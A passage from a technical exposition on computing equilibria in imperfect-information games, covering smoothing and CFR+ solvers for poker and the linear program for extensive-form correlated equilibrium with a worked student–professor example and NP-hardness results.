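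These figures cover only opponents who see the same buckets. Zinkevich and colleagues could not compute exploitability in the full game, so they played matches. The ten-bucket program beat the five-bucket one by 20 thousandths of a small bet per hand, and beat a descendant of Billings and colleagues' program by 55 thousandths. Programs with finer buckets won consistently, so solving larger abstractions led directly to better play.

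### Smoothing

Andrew Gilpin, Samid Hoda, Javier Peña and Tuomas Sandholm took a different first-order route in the same year. Player 2 wants to minimize $\max_x x^\top A y$, a function of *y* made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. A gradient method behaves badly at a kink, because the gradient jumps there and doesn't indicate how far away the minimum is. Smoothing, an idea of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, rounds off the kinks by charging player 1 a small fee for concentrated strategies:

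$$F_\mu(y) = \max_x \big\{ x^\top A y - \mu\, d(x) \big\}.$$

The function *d*, called a prox-function, is zero at a central strategy and curves upward in every direction. If *D* is its largest value, the smoothed function is at most μ*D* below the true one.

For a payoff table one can take $d(x) = \ln m + \sum_i x_i \ln x_i$, where *m* is the number of rows. Player 1's smoothed response gives row *i* a probability proportional to $e^{(Ay)_i/\mu}$. In the small table with payments 10 and 20 for *U* and 15 and −5 for *V*, if player 2 starts with even odds on *p* and *q*, *U* earns 15 and *V* earns 5. An exact best response would be *U* alone, but with μ = 5 the smoothed response plays *U* with probability 0.88 and *V* with probability 0.12. Against this response, *p* costs player 2 about 10.6 and *q* about 17.0. A simple gradient step multiplies each probability by $e^{-0.1 \times \text{cost}}$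 and rescales, which raises the probability of *p* from 0.5 to 0.66.

Repeating such steps leads to the minimum of the smoothed function, which isn't quite the equilibrium. At that minimum *p* has probability 0.718 for μ = 5, 0.810 for μ = 1 and 0.831 for μ = 0.1, while its equilibrium probability is 5/6. The loss compared with the game's value is 1.16, 0.23 and 0.023, so it shrinks in proportion to μ. But a smaller μ makes the smoothed function bend more sharply, so the steps must be shorter. Nesterov's accelerated methods combine each gradient with earlier ones, and with μ proportional to the target error ε they need on the order of 1/ε steps.

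For a tree, the method needs a prox-function that still allows the smoothed response to come out of a single pass. One solution places an entropy term like the one above at each information set and multiplies it by the weight of the sequence leading there. Working from the leaves to the root, the pass then replaces the maximum at each information set with the smooth quantity

$$\mu \ln \sum_c e^{w_{hc}/\mu},$$

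up to a constant. *Smoothing Techniques for Computing Nash Equilibria of Sequential Games*, the 2010 journal version, presents the construction of such functions as its central contribution. Its implementation computed approximate equilibria of games more than four orders of magnitude larger than earlier approaches had handled.

Part of this gain came from storing the payoff matrix as smaller matrices. In poker, the payoff at a leaf is the size of the pot, which depends on the betting, times a factor that depends on the cards. A small matrix for the betting and another for the cards can therefore replace the huge matrix of all combinations.

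### How many passes

The bounds for these methods differ greatly at high accuracy. *First-order algorithm with O(ln(1/ε)) convergence for ε-equilibrium in two-person zero-sum games* gives a third bound by repeatedly restarting the smoothing method with a smaller target error. The gap is piecewise linear, so a point with gap δ lies within a distance proportional to δ of some equilibrium. The distance from each starting point to an equilibrium therefore shrinks by the same factor as the target error, and every stage takes about the same number of steps. The total is on the order of κ ln(1/ε) steps, where κ depends on the payoff matrix and can be very large.

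The following counts set all other constants to 1 and take κ = 1,000.

| Target gap ε | 1/ε² (regret minimization) | 1/ε (smoothing) | κ ln(1/ε) (restarted smoothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 4,605 |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 10,000 | 9,210 |
| 0.000001 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 13,816 |

At one pass per second, the last row means about 32,000 years, 12 days and 4 hours.

In practice the order is often different, because the bound for regret minimization is very pessimistic. For the hand-solved game the bound on the gap is 389/√*T*, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would take about 15 million rounds. After four rounds the bound is 194, while the actual gap is 2.06.

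Resetting negative regret totals to zero after each round, as the variant CFR+ does, made regret minimization faster still. In the example, *V* has a regret total of −5.75 after three rounds. This total can rise by at most 1 per round, so without the reset player 1 ignores *V* for at least six more rounds, even if player 2 always plays *p*, against which *V* is better. With the reset alone, player 1 would play *V* a quarter of the time by round 4.

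In January 2015 Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta announced that they had used CFR+ to solve two-player limit hold'em, with all its 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, without grouping them into buckets. The computation made 1,579 passes and ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Solution to Simplest Poker Game Is Just the Beginning*, Sandholm called it the largest imperfect-information game essentially solved to that date. The remaining exploitability was too small for a human to detect in a lifetime of play.

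Smoothing methods eventually became competitive with variants of CFR on some large games. *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique* (2018) reported this for one such method, tested on late stages of no-limit hold'em hands played by the poker program Libratus.

No-limit hold'em is so large that even one full pass over the game tree takes too long. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes how programs that played against human experts dealt with this. Before the match, they computed a rough strategy for the whole game by sampling parts of the tree, usually with a Monte Carlo version of CFR. During play, they refined that strategy for the current situation, where the remaining tree was small enough for full passes.

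### Sparser linear programs

Linear programming became competitive on some of these games once researchers found a shorter way to write the payoffs. Suppose each player holds one of *n* cards and the higher card wins one unit. Player 1's payoffs form a matrix with 1 below the diagonal and −1 above it, which has *n*(*n* − 1) nonzero entries. But we can add running totals of player 2's weights as new unknowns, defined by $z_i = z_{i-1} + y_i$ with $z_0 = 0$. Player 1 with card *i* beats the cards below it and loses to those above it, so the payoff is

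$$z_{i-1} - (z_n - z_i).$$

Each definition and each payoff has at most three nonzero coefficients. For 20 cards, this reduces 380 entries to 116. For the 1,326 two-card hands in Texas hold'em, ignoring ties and hands that share a card, it reduces 1.76 million entries to fewer than 8,000. The same reduction applies to every betting sequence that ends in a comparison of hands.

Brian Zhang and Sandholm published an algorithm in 2020 that finds savings of this kind automatically. It writes the payoff matrix as

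$$A = \hat A + U V^\top$$

with three matrices that together have far fewer nonzero entries than *A*. Player 2's program then gets extra unknowns *z* and becomes

$$\text{minimize } e^\top u \quad \text{subject to} \quad E^\top u - \hat A y - U z \ge 0, \quad z = V^\top y, \quad Fy = f, \quad y \ge 0.$$

In poker the program is only a logarithmic factor larger than the memory that CFR needs. Zhang and Sandholm showed on poker endgames that commercial solvers could then compete with the best versions of CFR. In 2022 Gabriele Farina and Sandholm traced the savings to the product structure of betting and cards that the smoothing methods had used, and obtained sparser factorizations much faster. A tree with unrelated random payoffs at its leaves lacks this structure, so such a factorization doesn't produce these savings there.

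### Solvers that only multiply

General-purpose LP solvers have also adopted first-order steps. For a program that minimizes $c^\top z$ subject to $Kz \ge b$ and $z \ge 0$, the primal–dual hybrid gradient method keeps a solution *z* and a vector *w* of multipliers for the constraints, and updates them by

$$z' = \big[z - \tau(c - K^\top w)\big]_+, \qquad w' = \big[w + \rho\,(b - K(2z' - z))\big]_+,$$

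where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative entries with zero and τ and ρ are step sizes. Each step multiplies once by *K* and once by its transpose. There is nothing to factorize, so the memory stays close to that of the program itself, and graphics processors carry out such multiplications very quickly. David Applegate and colleagues at Google built the solver PDLP on this method in 2021, with restarts that again make the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the accuracy. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang moved it to graphics processors in 2023, and at moderate accuracy it matched commercial solvers on standard test collections.

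On a game tree, the steps of such a solver enforce only the signs of the unknowns, so the weights of a player's sequences may not add up correctly until the method has nearly converged. A user who stops early has to turn the weights into move probabilities by dividing at each information set, and then compute the gap in a separate pass. CFR and smoothing, by contrast, always produce valid strategies and don't need the matrix *K*. But a general solver accepts any linear program, including one with additional constraints on the strategies.

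The choice between these methods depends mostly on memory and accuracy. If the factors fit into memory, an interior-point method is usually the better choice for a precise answer, because reducing the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ usually takes only a few more steps. Under the bound for regret minimization, the same improvement would take 10¹² times as many rounds. To get exact fractions, one can follow the interior-point run with simplex pivots to reach a corner, then recompute that corner in exact arithmetic. A linear program also makes it easy to choose among several optimal strategies, by fixing the value of the game as a constraint and optimizing something else. For trees with many billions of nodes and no structure that shrinks the payoff matrix, the factors don't fit, and first-order methods are the practical choice.

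## The linear program for extensive-form correlated equilibrium, 2008

In games given as payoff tables, finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, but if a mediator can recommend moves to the players, a linear program can find the best correlated equilibrium. Forges and von Stengel looked for a kind of correlated equilibrium that would make this possible for game trees.

The obvious candidate is the normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), which is the correlated equilibrium of the tree's payoff table. The mediator privately tells each player a complete plan before play starts. The linear program for the NFCE has one unknown for each pair of plans. If the student in the application game has ten signals instead of two, the tree has only 63 nodes, but the program has 20,480 unknowns and more than a million inequalities.

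Forges and von Stengel (2002), in *Computationally efficient coordination in game trees*, reported that this kind of correlation leads to NP-hard problems even with two players and no chance moves, which casts doubt on finding a shorter way to write this program. They proposed the extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) instead and worked it out in full in their 2008 article *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*.

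### Sealed envelopes

An EFCE differs from an NFCE in when the players learn their recommendations. The mediator still draws a plan for every player before the game starts, but seals each recommended move in an envelope marked with its information set. A player may open an envelope only on reaching that information set. Because all the envelopes are filled before the first move, their contents can't depend on what another player has done.

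A player can obey for a while and then make a different move from the one in the envelope. After that, the player gets no more recommendations and chooses alone. The distribution is an EFCE if no player can gain in this way, wherever they stop obeying and whatever they do afterwards. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, describe each such deviation by a trigger, which is a particular recommended move at a particular information set, and a continuation, which is the player's own plan for the rest of the game once that recommendation arrives.

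One can also describe the arrangement as a larger game. In the version in Marchesi and Gatti's *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020), chance first draws the plans, and the players then play the original tree. Each information set splits into several, one for each list of recommendations that the player may have received by then. For example, the student's first information set splits into one where the envelope contains G and one where it contains B. A distribution is an EFCE if obeying every recommendation is a Nash equilibrium of this extended game.

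Every NFCE is also an EFCE. A player who knows their whole plan from the start can imitate anything a player with sealed envelopes could do, so if a player who knows the plan can't gain by deviating, neither can one with sealed envelopes. Some EFCEs are not NFCEs, and the application game shows how much the timing of the recommendations can matter.

### The application game with a mediator

In an NFCE, the professor still refuses every student. Suppose the mediator tells the student to pick G and send X, and let *a* be the probability, given this recommendation, that the professor's plan is to accept X. Obeying gives the student 4*a*, but picking B and sending X gives 6*a*, so the student obeys only if *a* = 0. The same holds for G with Y, so the professor never accepts a student who picks G.

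If an obedient student sends X to a professor whose plan accepts X, the student must be a B, since the professor never accepts a G. The professor then gets 0 from accepting and would get 6 from refusing, so the professor would disobey if this combination had positive probability. Hence the professor never accepts a B either, and every NFCE gives the payoffs (0, 6), as every Nash equilibrium does.

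Sealed envelopes allow a better outcome. The mediator tosses a fair coin to choose signal X or Y. The student's first envelope contains the recommendation G, and the envelope to be opened after picking G contains the chosen signal. The professor's envelopes contain recommendations to accept the chosen signal and refuse the other.

When the student opens the first envelope, both signals are equally likely to be the right one. Obeying leads to acceptance and a payoff of 4. A student who picks B instead receives no further recommendation and has to guess the signal, which gives 6 half the time, or 3 on average. After picking G, the student gets 4 from the recommended signal and 0 from the other. The professor, on seeing the chosen signal, concludes that the student is a G and gets 10 by accepting instead of 6 by refusing. The resulting payoffs, (4, 10), have the highest sum of any leaf, 14.

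The signal works as a password that the student learns only after committing to a type. In practice, someone must check that the student has picked G before handing over the second envelope. If the student could look inside earlier, the scheme would reduce to the NFCE case.

We can find every EFCE payoff pair in this game. Let α be the probability that the professor accepts a G, and β the probability that the professor accepts a B. The professor obeys recommendations to accept only if 10α ≥ 6(α + β), which simplifies to β ≤ 2α/3. The student's payoff is 4α + 6β and the professor's is 6 + 4α − 6β. This constraint and α + β ≤ 1 confine the (student, professor) payoffs to a triangle with corners (0, 6), (4, 10) and (4.8, 6).

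The coin scheme reaches the second corner. To reach the third, the mediator uses the same coin but recommends B with probability 2/5, and in that case puts the chosen signal in the envelope for type B. The professor then accepts every obedient student, three fifths of whom are Gs, and gets 6 on average, the same as from refusing. A student who is told G in the first envelope still expects only 3 from switching to B. The mediator can also choose at random among the schemes for the three corners, so every point of the triangle is possible.

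### One agent per information set

Von Stengel and Forges also studied an agent-form version. Each information set has its own agent, who has the player's payoffs but controls only the move at that set. In an agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE), no agent gains by disobeying while all the others obey, including the other agents of the same player. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, illustrate the difference with a driver who gets directions through a city. An EFCE must deter the driver from abandoning the directions at any point for the rest of the trip, whereas an AFCE must deter only a departure at one intersection, after which the driver follows the directions again.

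This weaker requirement makes the coin unnecessary in the application game. The mediator can recommend G with X, tell the professor to accept only X, and put Y in the envelope for type B. If the agent at the root picks B, a different agent chooses the signal. That agent obeys and sends Y, and the professor refuses. So this is an AFCE with payoffs (4, 10). A student who controlled both moves would pick B and send X, for a payoff of 6.

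The contents of the unused envelopes have caused some confusion about whether every EFCE is an AFCE. Suppose that in the coin scheme the mediator also puts the accepted signal in the envelope for type B. If a disobedient student gets no more envelopes, the scheme is still an EFCE. It isn't an AFCE, though, because the agent at the root can pick B and rely on the next agent to obey and send the accepted signal, which gives a payoff of 6.

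Cheval and colleagues nevertheless list every EFCE as an AFCE, following the 2008 article, while Morrill and colleagues treat this as a misconception. The disagreement comes from two definitions of EFCE. Von Stengel told Morrill and colleagues in 2020 that he had meant players to keep receiving recommendations whatever they had done before. Under that definition, the scheme with the accepted signal in B's envelope isn't an EFCE either, since the student could pick B and open the envelope. In nearly all later work, players stop receiving recommendations once they disobey one.

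The choice of definition doesn't affect the equilibrium outcomes. With perfect recall, only one sequence leads to each information set, so once the mediator has drawn a player's plan, it knows which envelopes that player could reach only by disobeying. It can fill each of those envelopes with a move that doesn't depend on the draw, so that opening them reveals nothing. In the coin scheme, the envelope for type B could always contain X. *On the Outcome Equivalence of Extensive-Form and Behavioral Correlated Equilibria* (2024) treats the equivalence in general and calls the version in which recommendations continue "behavioral".

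### The correlation plan

Computing an EFCE requires a short description of the mediator's distribution. The sequence form treats each product of one player's move probabilities as a single variable. Von Stengel and Forges likewise used one variable for each product $x_\sigma y_\tau$ of the two players' sequence weights.

Let $z(\sigma, \tau)$ be the probability that the mediator's draw contains all the moves of σ for player 1 and all the moves of τ for player 2. The table of these numbers is the correlation plan. If the players randomize independently, then $z(\sigma,\tau) = x_\sigma y_\tau$, so each Nash equilibrium corresponds to a table of such products. A mediator can also produce tables that aren't products, and dropping the product requirement makes the conditions linear.

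The program needs entries only for relevant pairs of sequences. A pair (σ, τ) is relevant if either sequence is empty, or if some path through the tree passes through the information sets of both sequences' last moves. For example, if player 1 opens with a public choice between two separate games, a sequence of player 1 in the first game and one of player 2 in the second never affect the same play, so the program can omit that pair. The relevant pairs include the pair for every leaf and every pair that a player needs to judge a deviation. Even if all pairs are relevant, the number of entries is at most quadratic in the size of the tree.

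The numbers have to fit together. Write $\sigma_h$ for the sequence that leads player 1 to information set *h*, and $\tau_k$ for the sequence that leads player 2 to *k*. The consistency constraints are

$$\begin{aligned}
&z(\varnothing,\varnothing) = 1, \qquad z \ge 0,\\
&\sum_{c} z(\sigma_h c, \tau) = z(\sigma_h, \tau) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and every relevant } \tau,\\
&\sum_{d} z(\sigma, \tau_k d) = z(\sigma, \tau_k) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and every relevant } \sigma,
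\end{aligned}$$

where *c* runs over the moves at *h* and *d* over the moves at *k*. These are the rules for realization plans again, except that they now hold separately for each sequence of the other player. In words, whatever the mediator recommends to player 2, the probability of recommending $\sigma_h$ to player 1 must split completely among the moves at *h*.

In the application game, all 7 × 5 = 35 pairs are relevant, and there are 30 equations. Let $a_X$ and $r_X$ now stand for the professor's moves of accepting and refusing after X, and $a_Y$ and $r_Y$ for those after Y. The coin scheme has this correlation plan:

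| | ∅ | $a_X$ | $r_X$ | $a_Y$ | $r_Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| G | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| GX | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| GY | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The rows for B, BX and BY contain only zeros. In each column, the entries for GX and GY add up to the entry for G. In each row, the entries for $a_X$ and $r_X$ add up to the entry in the first column, and so do those for $a_Y$ and $r_Y$. The last two rows show the correlation, since independent randomizing would put 1/4 in each of their eight cells on the right.

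### Obeying and deviating

The incentive constraints compare two payoffs for every recommendation a player can receive. Let σ be a nonempty sequence of player 1 whose last move is at information set *h*. The first payoff, $u_\sigma$, is what player 1 gets in total from the plays in which the mediator recommends σ and everyone obeys. With the payoff matrix *A* of the sequence form, it is

$$u_\sigma = \sum_\tau A_{\sigma\tau}\, z(\sigma,\tau) + \sum_{h'} \sum_{c} u_{\sigma c},$$

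where *h′* runs over the information sets that player 1 can reach next after σ, and *c* over the moves there. Plays that end without another move of player 1 contribute to the first sum, and later recommendations contribute to the second.

The second payoff is the best that player 1 can get by ignoring the recommendation at *h*. Player 1 then has no new information about the mediator's draw beyond the fact that it contains σ, so the weight of player 2's sequence τ is $z(\sigma,\tau)$ for the rest of the game. Let $v^\sigma_k$ be the best payoff from information set *k* onward, where *k* is either *h* itself or a later information set of player 1. For every move *d* at *k*,

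$$v^\sigma_k \ \ge\ \sum_\tau A_{\sigma_k d,\,\tau}\, z(\sigma,\tau) + \sum_{k'} v^\sigma_{k'},$$

where *k′* runs over the information sets that player 1 can reach next after *d*. Obeying is optimal if

$$u_\sigma \ge v^\sigma_h.$$

Both sides leave out the division by $z(\sigma,\varnothing)$, the probability of hearing σ, because it would cancel, as it did for payoff tables. Player 2 has the same constraints with the matrix *B*. The lower bounds on $v$ have the form of the best-response dual for zero-sum trees, with $z(\sigma,\tau)$ in place of the opponent's weights. *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games* (Farina, 2023) derives them by first requiring that the best continuation after each trigger bring no gain, which puts a maximization inside a constraint, and then replacing the maximization with its dual.

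For a student whose first envelope says G, the constraints of the application game are

$$\begin{aligned}
u_G &= 4z(GX,a_X) + 4z(GY,a_Y),\\
v_G &\ge 4z(G,a_X), \quad v_G \ge 4z(G,a_Y),\\
v_B &\ge 6z(G,a_X), \quad v_B \ge 6z(G,a_Y),\\
v_T &\ge v_G, \quad v_T \ge v_B, \quad u_G \ge v_T.
\end{aligned}$$

The variable $v_T$ corresponds to the choice of type, and $v_G$ and $v_B$ to the choice of signal after each type. In the coin scheme, $u_G = 4$. A student who picks G but ignores the second envelope gets $v_G = 2$, and one who picks B gets $v_B = 3$. So $v_T = 3$, and the constraint $u_G \ge v_T$ holds with a margin of 1.

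The corresponding NFCE constraints would compare 4 and 6 separately for each signal, as in $4z(GX,a_X) \ge 6z(GX,a_X)$, which forces $z(GX,a_X)$ to be zero. The EFCE constraints add the two cases on the left before comparing, because the student doesn't yet know which one applies.

The professor has two constraints after X. If the recommendation in the envelope is to accept, obeying requires $10z(GX,a_X) \ge 6z(GX,a_X) + 6z(BX,a_X)$. If it is to refuse, obeying requires $6z(GX,r_X) + 6z(BX,r_X) \ge 10z(GX,r_X)$. In the coin scheme, the first constraint becomes 5 ≥ 3. The second becomes 0 ≥ 0 because the student never sends X when the professor's recommendation is to refuse it.

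Any linear function of *z* can serve as the objective. The sum of the payoffs, for example, is $\sum_{\sigma,\tau}(A_{\sigma\tau}+B_{\sigma\tau})\,z(\sigma,\tau)$, and its maximum in the application game is 14. The program is larger than the one for an NFCE if there are only a few signals, but it grows much more slowly.

| Signals | Unknowns, NFCE program | Unknowns, EFCE program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 59 |
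| 5 | 320 | 191 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 571 |
| 30 | 64 billion | 4,091 |

The 2008 theorem establishes that a polynomial number of such consistency and incentive constraints describes the set of all EFCEs in a two-player tree with perfect recall and no chance moves. One can therefore find, in time polynomial in the size of the tree, an EFCE that is best for a given linear objective. The theorem also establishes that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-size description can exist for the NFCEs of the same trees or for the EFCEs of trees with chance moves. The algorithm of November 2026 strengthens the polynomial-time result, since the number of arithmetic steps no longer depends on the digits of the payoffs.

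The theorem doesn't cover AFCEs either, although their constraints look simpler. In an AFCE, a student who picks B against the recommendation will send whatever signal is in the envelope for type B. Evaluating this deviation requires the joint probability that the mediator recommends G at the root, Y for a student of type B, and acceptance of X. No entry of *z* gives that probability, because no single sequence contains both G and BY. Von Stengel and Forges left open how hard it is to find the best AFCE in a two-player tree without chance moves. Cheval and colleagues proved in 2025 that the problem is NP-hard.

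### Filling the envelopes from the table

The program returns a table of numbers, which the mediator must turn into recommendations. Every correlation plan that comes from a mediator satisfies the consistency constraints, but the theorem also requires the converse, that every table satisfying them comes from some distribution over pairs of plans. The proof of the converse gives a procedure for drawing the recommendations one at a time.

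Suppose the mediator has so far chosen the sequence σ for player 1 and τ for player 2. The candidates for the next draw are the information sets to which σ leads player 1 and those to which τ leads player 2. A candidate *h* of player 1 and a candidate *k* of player 2 affect each other only if some play passes through both, in which case we call them linked. The procedure works because, without chance moves, one information set belongs to every linked pair.

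To see this, suppose there were two linked pairs with nothing in common, *h* with *k* and *h′* with *k′*. Take a play through *h* and *k* and another through *h′* and *k′*. Player 1 makes the same moves before *h* as before *h′*, so the plays must diverge at another player's node, which without chance moves belongs to player 2. If both *k* and *k′* came after that node, player 2 would have made different moves on the way to them, so they couldn't both follow the same sequence τ. If either came at or before that node, it would lie on both plays, so one of *k* and *k′* would come after the other on the same play. Player 2's sequence to the later one would then include a move at the earlier one, so again they couldn't both follow τ.

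So the mediator can start with the information set that all linked pairs share. If it belongs to player 1, the mediator recommends the move *c* there with probability

$$\frac{z(\sigma c,\tau)}{z(\sigma,\tau)},$$

and continues with σ*c* and τ. The consistency constraints guarantee that these probabilities add up to 1. Candidates that aren't linked to any other never meet in a play, and the mediator can draw their moves separately. When we multiply the fractions, the numerators and denominators cancel as they did for behaviour strategies, and the product is the entry of *z* for the pair of sequences drawn.

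In the coin scheme, the mediator first draws the student's recommended type, which is G with probability 1. It then draws the signal, X or Y with probability 1/2 each. If the signal is X, the mediator recommends acceptance after X with probability $z(GX,a_X)/z(GX,\varnothing) = 1$ and acceptance after Y with probability $z(GX,a_Y)/z(GX,\varnothing) = 0$. Both fractions use the recommended sequence GX, even if the student picks B. If the professor's recommendation depended on the student's actual moves, it would reveal them.

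The procedure also requires perfect recall. The consistency constraints depend on it for the same reason the rules for realization plans do, and the proof that linked pairs overlap uses the property that a player's sequence at a later information set contains the player's moves at earlier ones.

### A table that no mediator can produce

If chance can move, two plays can diverge at a chance node, and there may be linked pairs with nothing in common. Suppose chance deals each of two players one of two cards, with all four deals possible. Each player sees only their own card and goes left or right without seeing the other's move. Player 1's moves are *L* and *R* with the first card and *L′* and *R′* with the second. Player 2's are likewise *l* and *r*, then *l′* and *r′*. Von Stengel and Forges used a table of the following kind to show that the consistency constraints are no longer enough.

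| | *l* | *r* | *l′* | *r′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *R* | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| *L′* | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| *R′* | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With 1/2 for each single move and 1 for the pair of empty sequences, the table satisfies every consistency constraint. For any one deal, the mediator could produce the four numbers that concern it, but the mediator must prepare the envelopes for all four deals at once. In the first column, the mediator recommends *L* exactly when recommending *l*, and *L′* exactly when recommending *l*, so *L* and *L′* always come together. In the third column, *L* also comes exactly when *l′* does, so *L′* and *l′* should always come together, but the table gives that pair probability 0.

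The error can change the linear program's result. Suppose all four deals are equally likely. Both players get 1 if they go the same way and 0 if they don't, except when both hold the second card, in which case they get 1 if they go different ways and 0 if they don't. The table above satisfies the program's constraints and gives each player a payoff of 1. No real mediator can achieve more than 3/4, because any pair of plans gives both players 0 in at least one of the four deals.

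In trees with chance moves, the program's value is therefore only an upper bound on what the best EFCE achieves. Farina gives a criterion for when the bound is tight for every objective. The consistency constraints define a polytope, and they describe exactly what the mediator can produce if and only if all entries at every corner are 0 or 1. Such a corner is a single pair of plans, and if all corners are of this kind, the mediator can produce any other point with a lottery over them. The table above is a corner with entries of 1/2.

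### Threats off the path

An EFCE can rely on a recommendation that the player would reject when the time came to follow it. Suppose player 1 can leave, with payoffs (1, 3), or take. If player 1 takes, player 2 can accept, with payoffs (2, 1), or fight, with payoffs (0, 0). Recommending that player 1 leave and player 2 fight is an EFCE, because player 1 expects 0 from taking. But once player 1 has taken, player 2 would get 0 by fighting and 1 by accepting. If the linear program maximizes the sum of the payoffs, its solution will have this outcome, because leaving gives a total of 4 and accepting gives only 3.

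The incentive constraints do not rule out the empty threat because they weight each payoff by the probability of the recommendations that lead to it. Player 2 compares 0 from fighting with $z(\text{take}, \text{fight})$ from accepting, which is also 0 if the mediator never recommends taking. Von Stengel and Forges built their definition on Nash equilibrium in the extended game. Nash equilibrium also allows empty threats in trees without a mediator, so correlation is not the cause.

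Some recommendations off the path are reasonable. In the coin scheme, the professor has to refuse a student who sends the wrong signal. Refusing is the best move as long as such a student is a G with probability at most 3/5. That belief is plausible, because a student who has picked G knows the right signal, while one who has picked B has to guess.

Marchesi and Gatti fix this defect by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes in following recommendations. Obeying must still be optimal when every wrong move has a small probability, and the equilibrium is the limit as these probabilities go to zero. In the example, player 1 now sometimes takes by mistake, so player 2 will not agree to fight. The mediator has to recommend accepting, player 1 takes, and the payoffs are (2, 1). Marchesi and Gatti prove that such an equilibrium always exists, is always an EFCE, and can be found in polynomial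 time for any number of players, with or without chance moves. Their algorithm finds one such equilibrium, not necessarily the best for a given objective.

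## Finding the best correlated equilibrium with chance moves or more players, 2008–2026

In games with chance moves, the linear program for the EFCE gives only an upper bound on the best payoff, and no polynomial-size program can give the exact value unless P = NP. *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* proves this by converting a logical formula into a game.

### Formulas as games

The game splits the forgetful player from the section on zero-sum trees into two players who each have perfect recall. Chance picks one of the formula's *n* clauses with equal probability. Player 2 sees the clause and picks one of its literals, such as "not *y*". Player 1 learns only which variable the literal contains, and declares that variable true or false. Both players get 1 if the declaration makes the literal true, and 0 otherwise.

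A plan of player 1 assigns a truth value to every variable. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the mediator can recommend it to player 1 and a true literal in each clause to player 2. Both always get 1, the highest payoff in the game, so neither gains by disobeying. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every plan of player 1 leaves at least one clause false, and chance picks that clause with probability 1/*n*. Every pair of plans, and therefore every lottery over such pairs, has an expected payoff of at most 1 − 1/*n*.

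Computing the best payoff therefore decides whether a formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. The tree has only two leaves for each literal in the formula. If one could write a linear program for the EFCEs of any such tree in polynomial time, solving it would decide satisfiability in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

Because the bound 1 − 1/*n* does not depend on the incentive constraints, the result also holds for NFCEs, AFCEs and the coarse notions. In a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), players decide before the game starts whether to follow the mediator throughout. In an extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE), they decide at each information set, before seeing the recommended move.

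The linear program overestimates the best payoff for the two-variable formula with clauses "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*". Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the best payoff is 3/4, but the program returns 1. In its solution, every truth value and every literal has probability 1/2, and player 2 picks a literal exactly when player 1's plan makes it true. For the first clause, this requires exactly one of *x* and *y* to be true. For the second, it requires *x* and *y* to have the same value. No plan can satisfy both conditions, but the program has no variable for the joint values of *x* and *y*, because no sequence of player 1 contains both declarations.

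Finding an equilibrium whose payoff is within 0.12 of the best is also NP-hard. The best payoff in the game equals the largest fraction of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, even if every clause has three literals, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses.

With three players, the problem is hard even without chance moves. Player 3 picks the clause instead of chance, and gets 1 if the literal is false and 0 if it is true. If the formula is satisfiable, the other two players can still get 1 each, and player 3 gets 0 from every clause. Otherwise, player 3 can ignore the mediator and pick a clause at random, which earns at least 1/*n*, so player 1 gets at most 1 − 1/*n*.

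### Replacing chance in the NFCE

To prove that the best NFCE is hard to find even without chance moves, von Stengel and Forges added a gadget, a small piece of game that makes a player randomize as chance would. The following game shows how a bet can do this.

Player 2 secretly picks one of the *n* clauses and one of its literals. Without seeing this choice, player 1 either bets on a clause or passes. A bet ends the game, and player 1 gets *n* if the clause is right and 0 otherwise, while player 2 gets 0 either way. After a pass, player 1 learns the literal's variable and declares it true or false. Both players get 1 if this makes the literal true and 0 otherwise.

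In an NFCE, player 1 reads a whole plan before the game starts, for example "pass, *x* true, *y* false". Given this plan, some clause has probability at least 1/*n*, so the best bet earns at least 1. Passing earns at most 1, so player 1 passes only if every clause has probability exactly 1/*n* and the declared values always make player 2's literal true. These values must then satisfy every clause. If the formula is unsatisfiable, player 1 never passes in any NFCE, and player 2 gets 0. If it is satisfiable, player 2 can pick a clause uniformly at random and a true literal in it, player 1 can pass, and both get 1, which is the best NFCE payoff for player 2.

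In an EFCE of the same game, both players can get 1 for any formula. The mediator picks a random clause and a literal in it, recommends a pass, and fills the envelope for the literal's variable with the value that makes the literal true. Player 1 opens this envelope only after giving up the bet. The values for different variables never have to be consistent with each other, so the best EFCE is easy to find here.

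### Public chance moves

Not every chance move causes trouble. Farina and Sandholm (2020), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, gave a condition under which the consistency constraints are still sufficient. Take a sequence σ of player 1 and a sequence τ of player 2. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two information sets that player 1 can reach next after σ, and $k$ and $k'$ two that player 2 can reach next after τ. As before, two information sets are linked if some play passes through both. The tree is triangle-free if it never happens that

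$$h \text{ is linked to } k, \qquad h \text{ is linked to } k', \qquad h' \text{ is linked to } k'.$$

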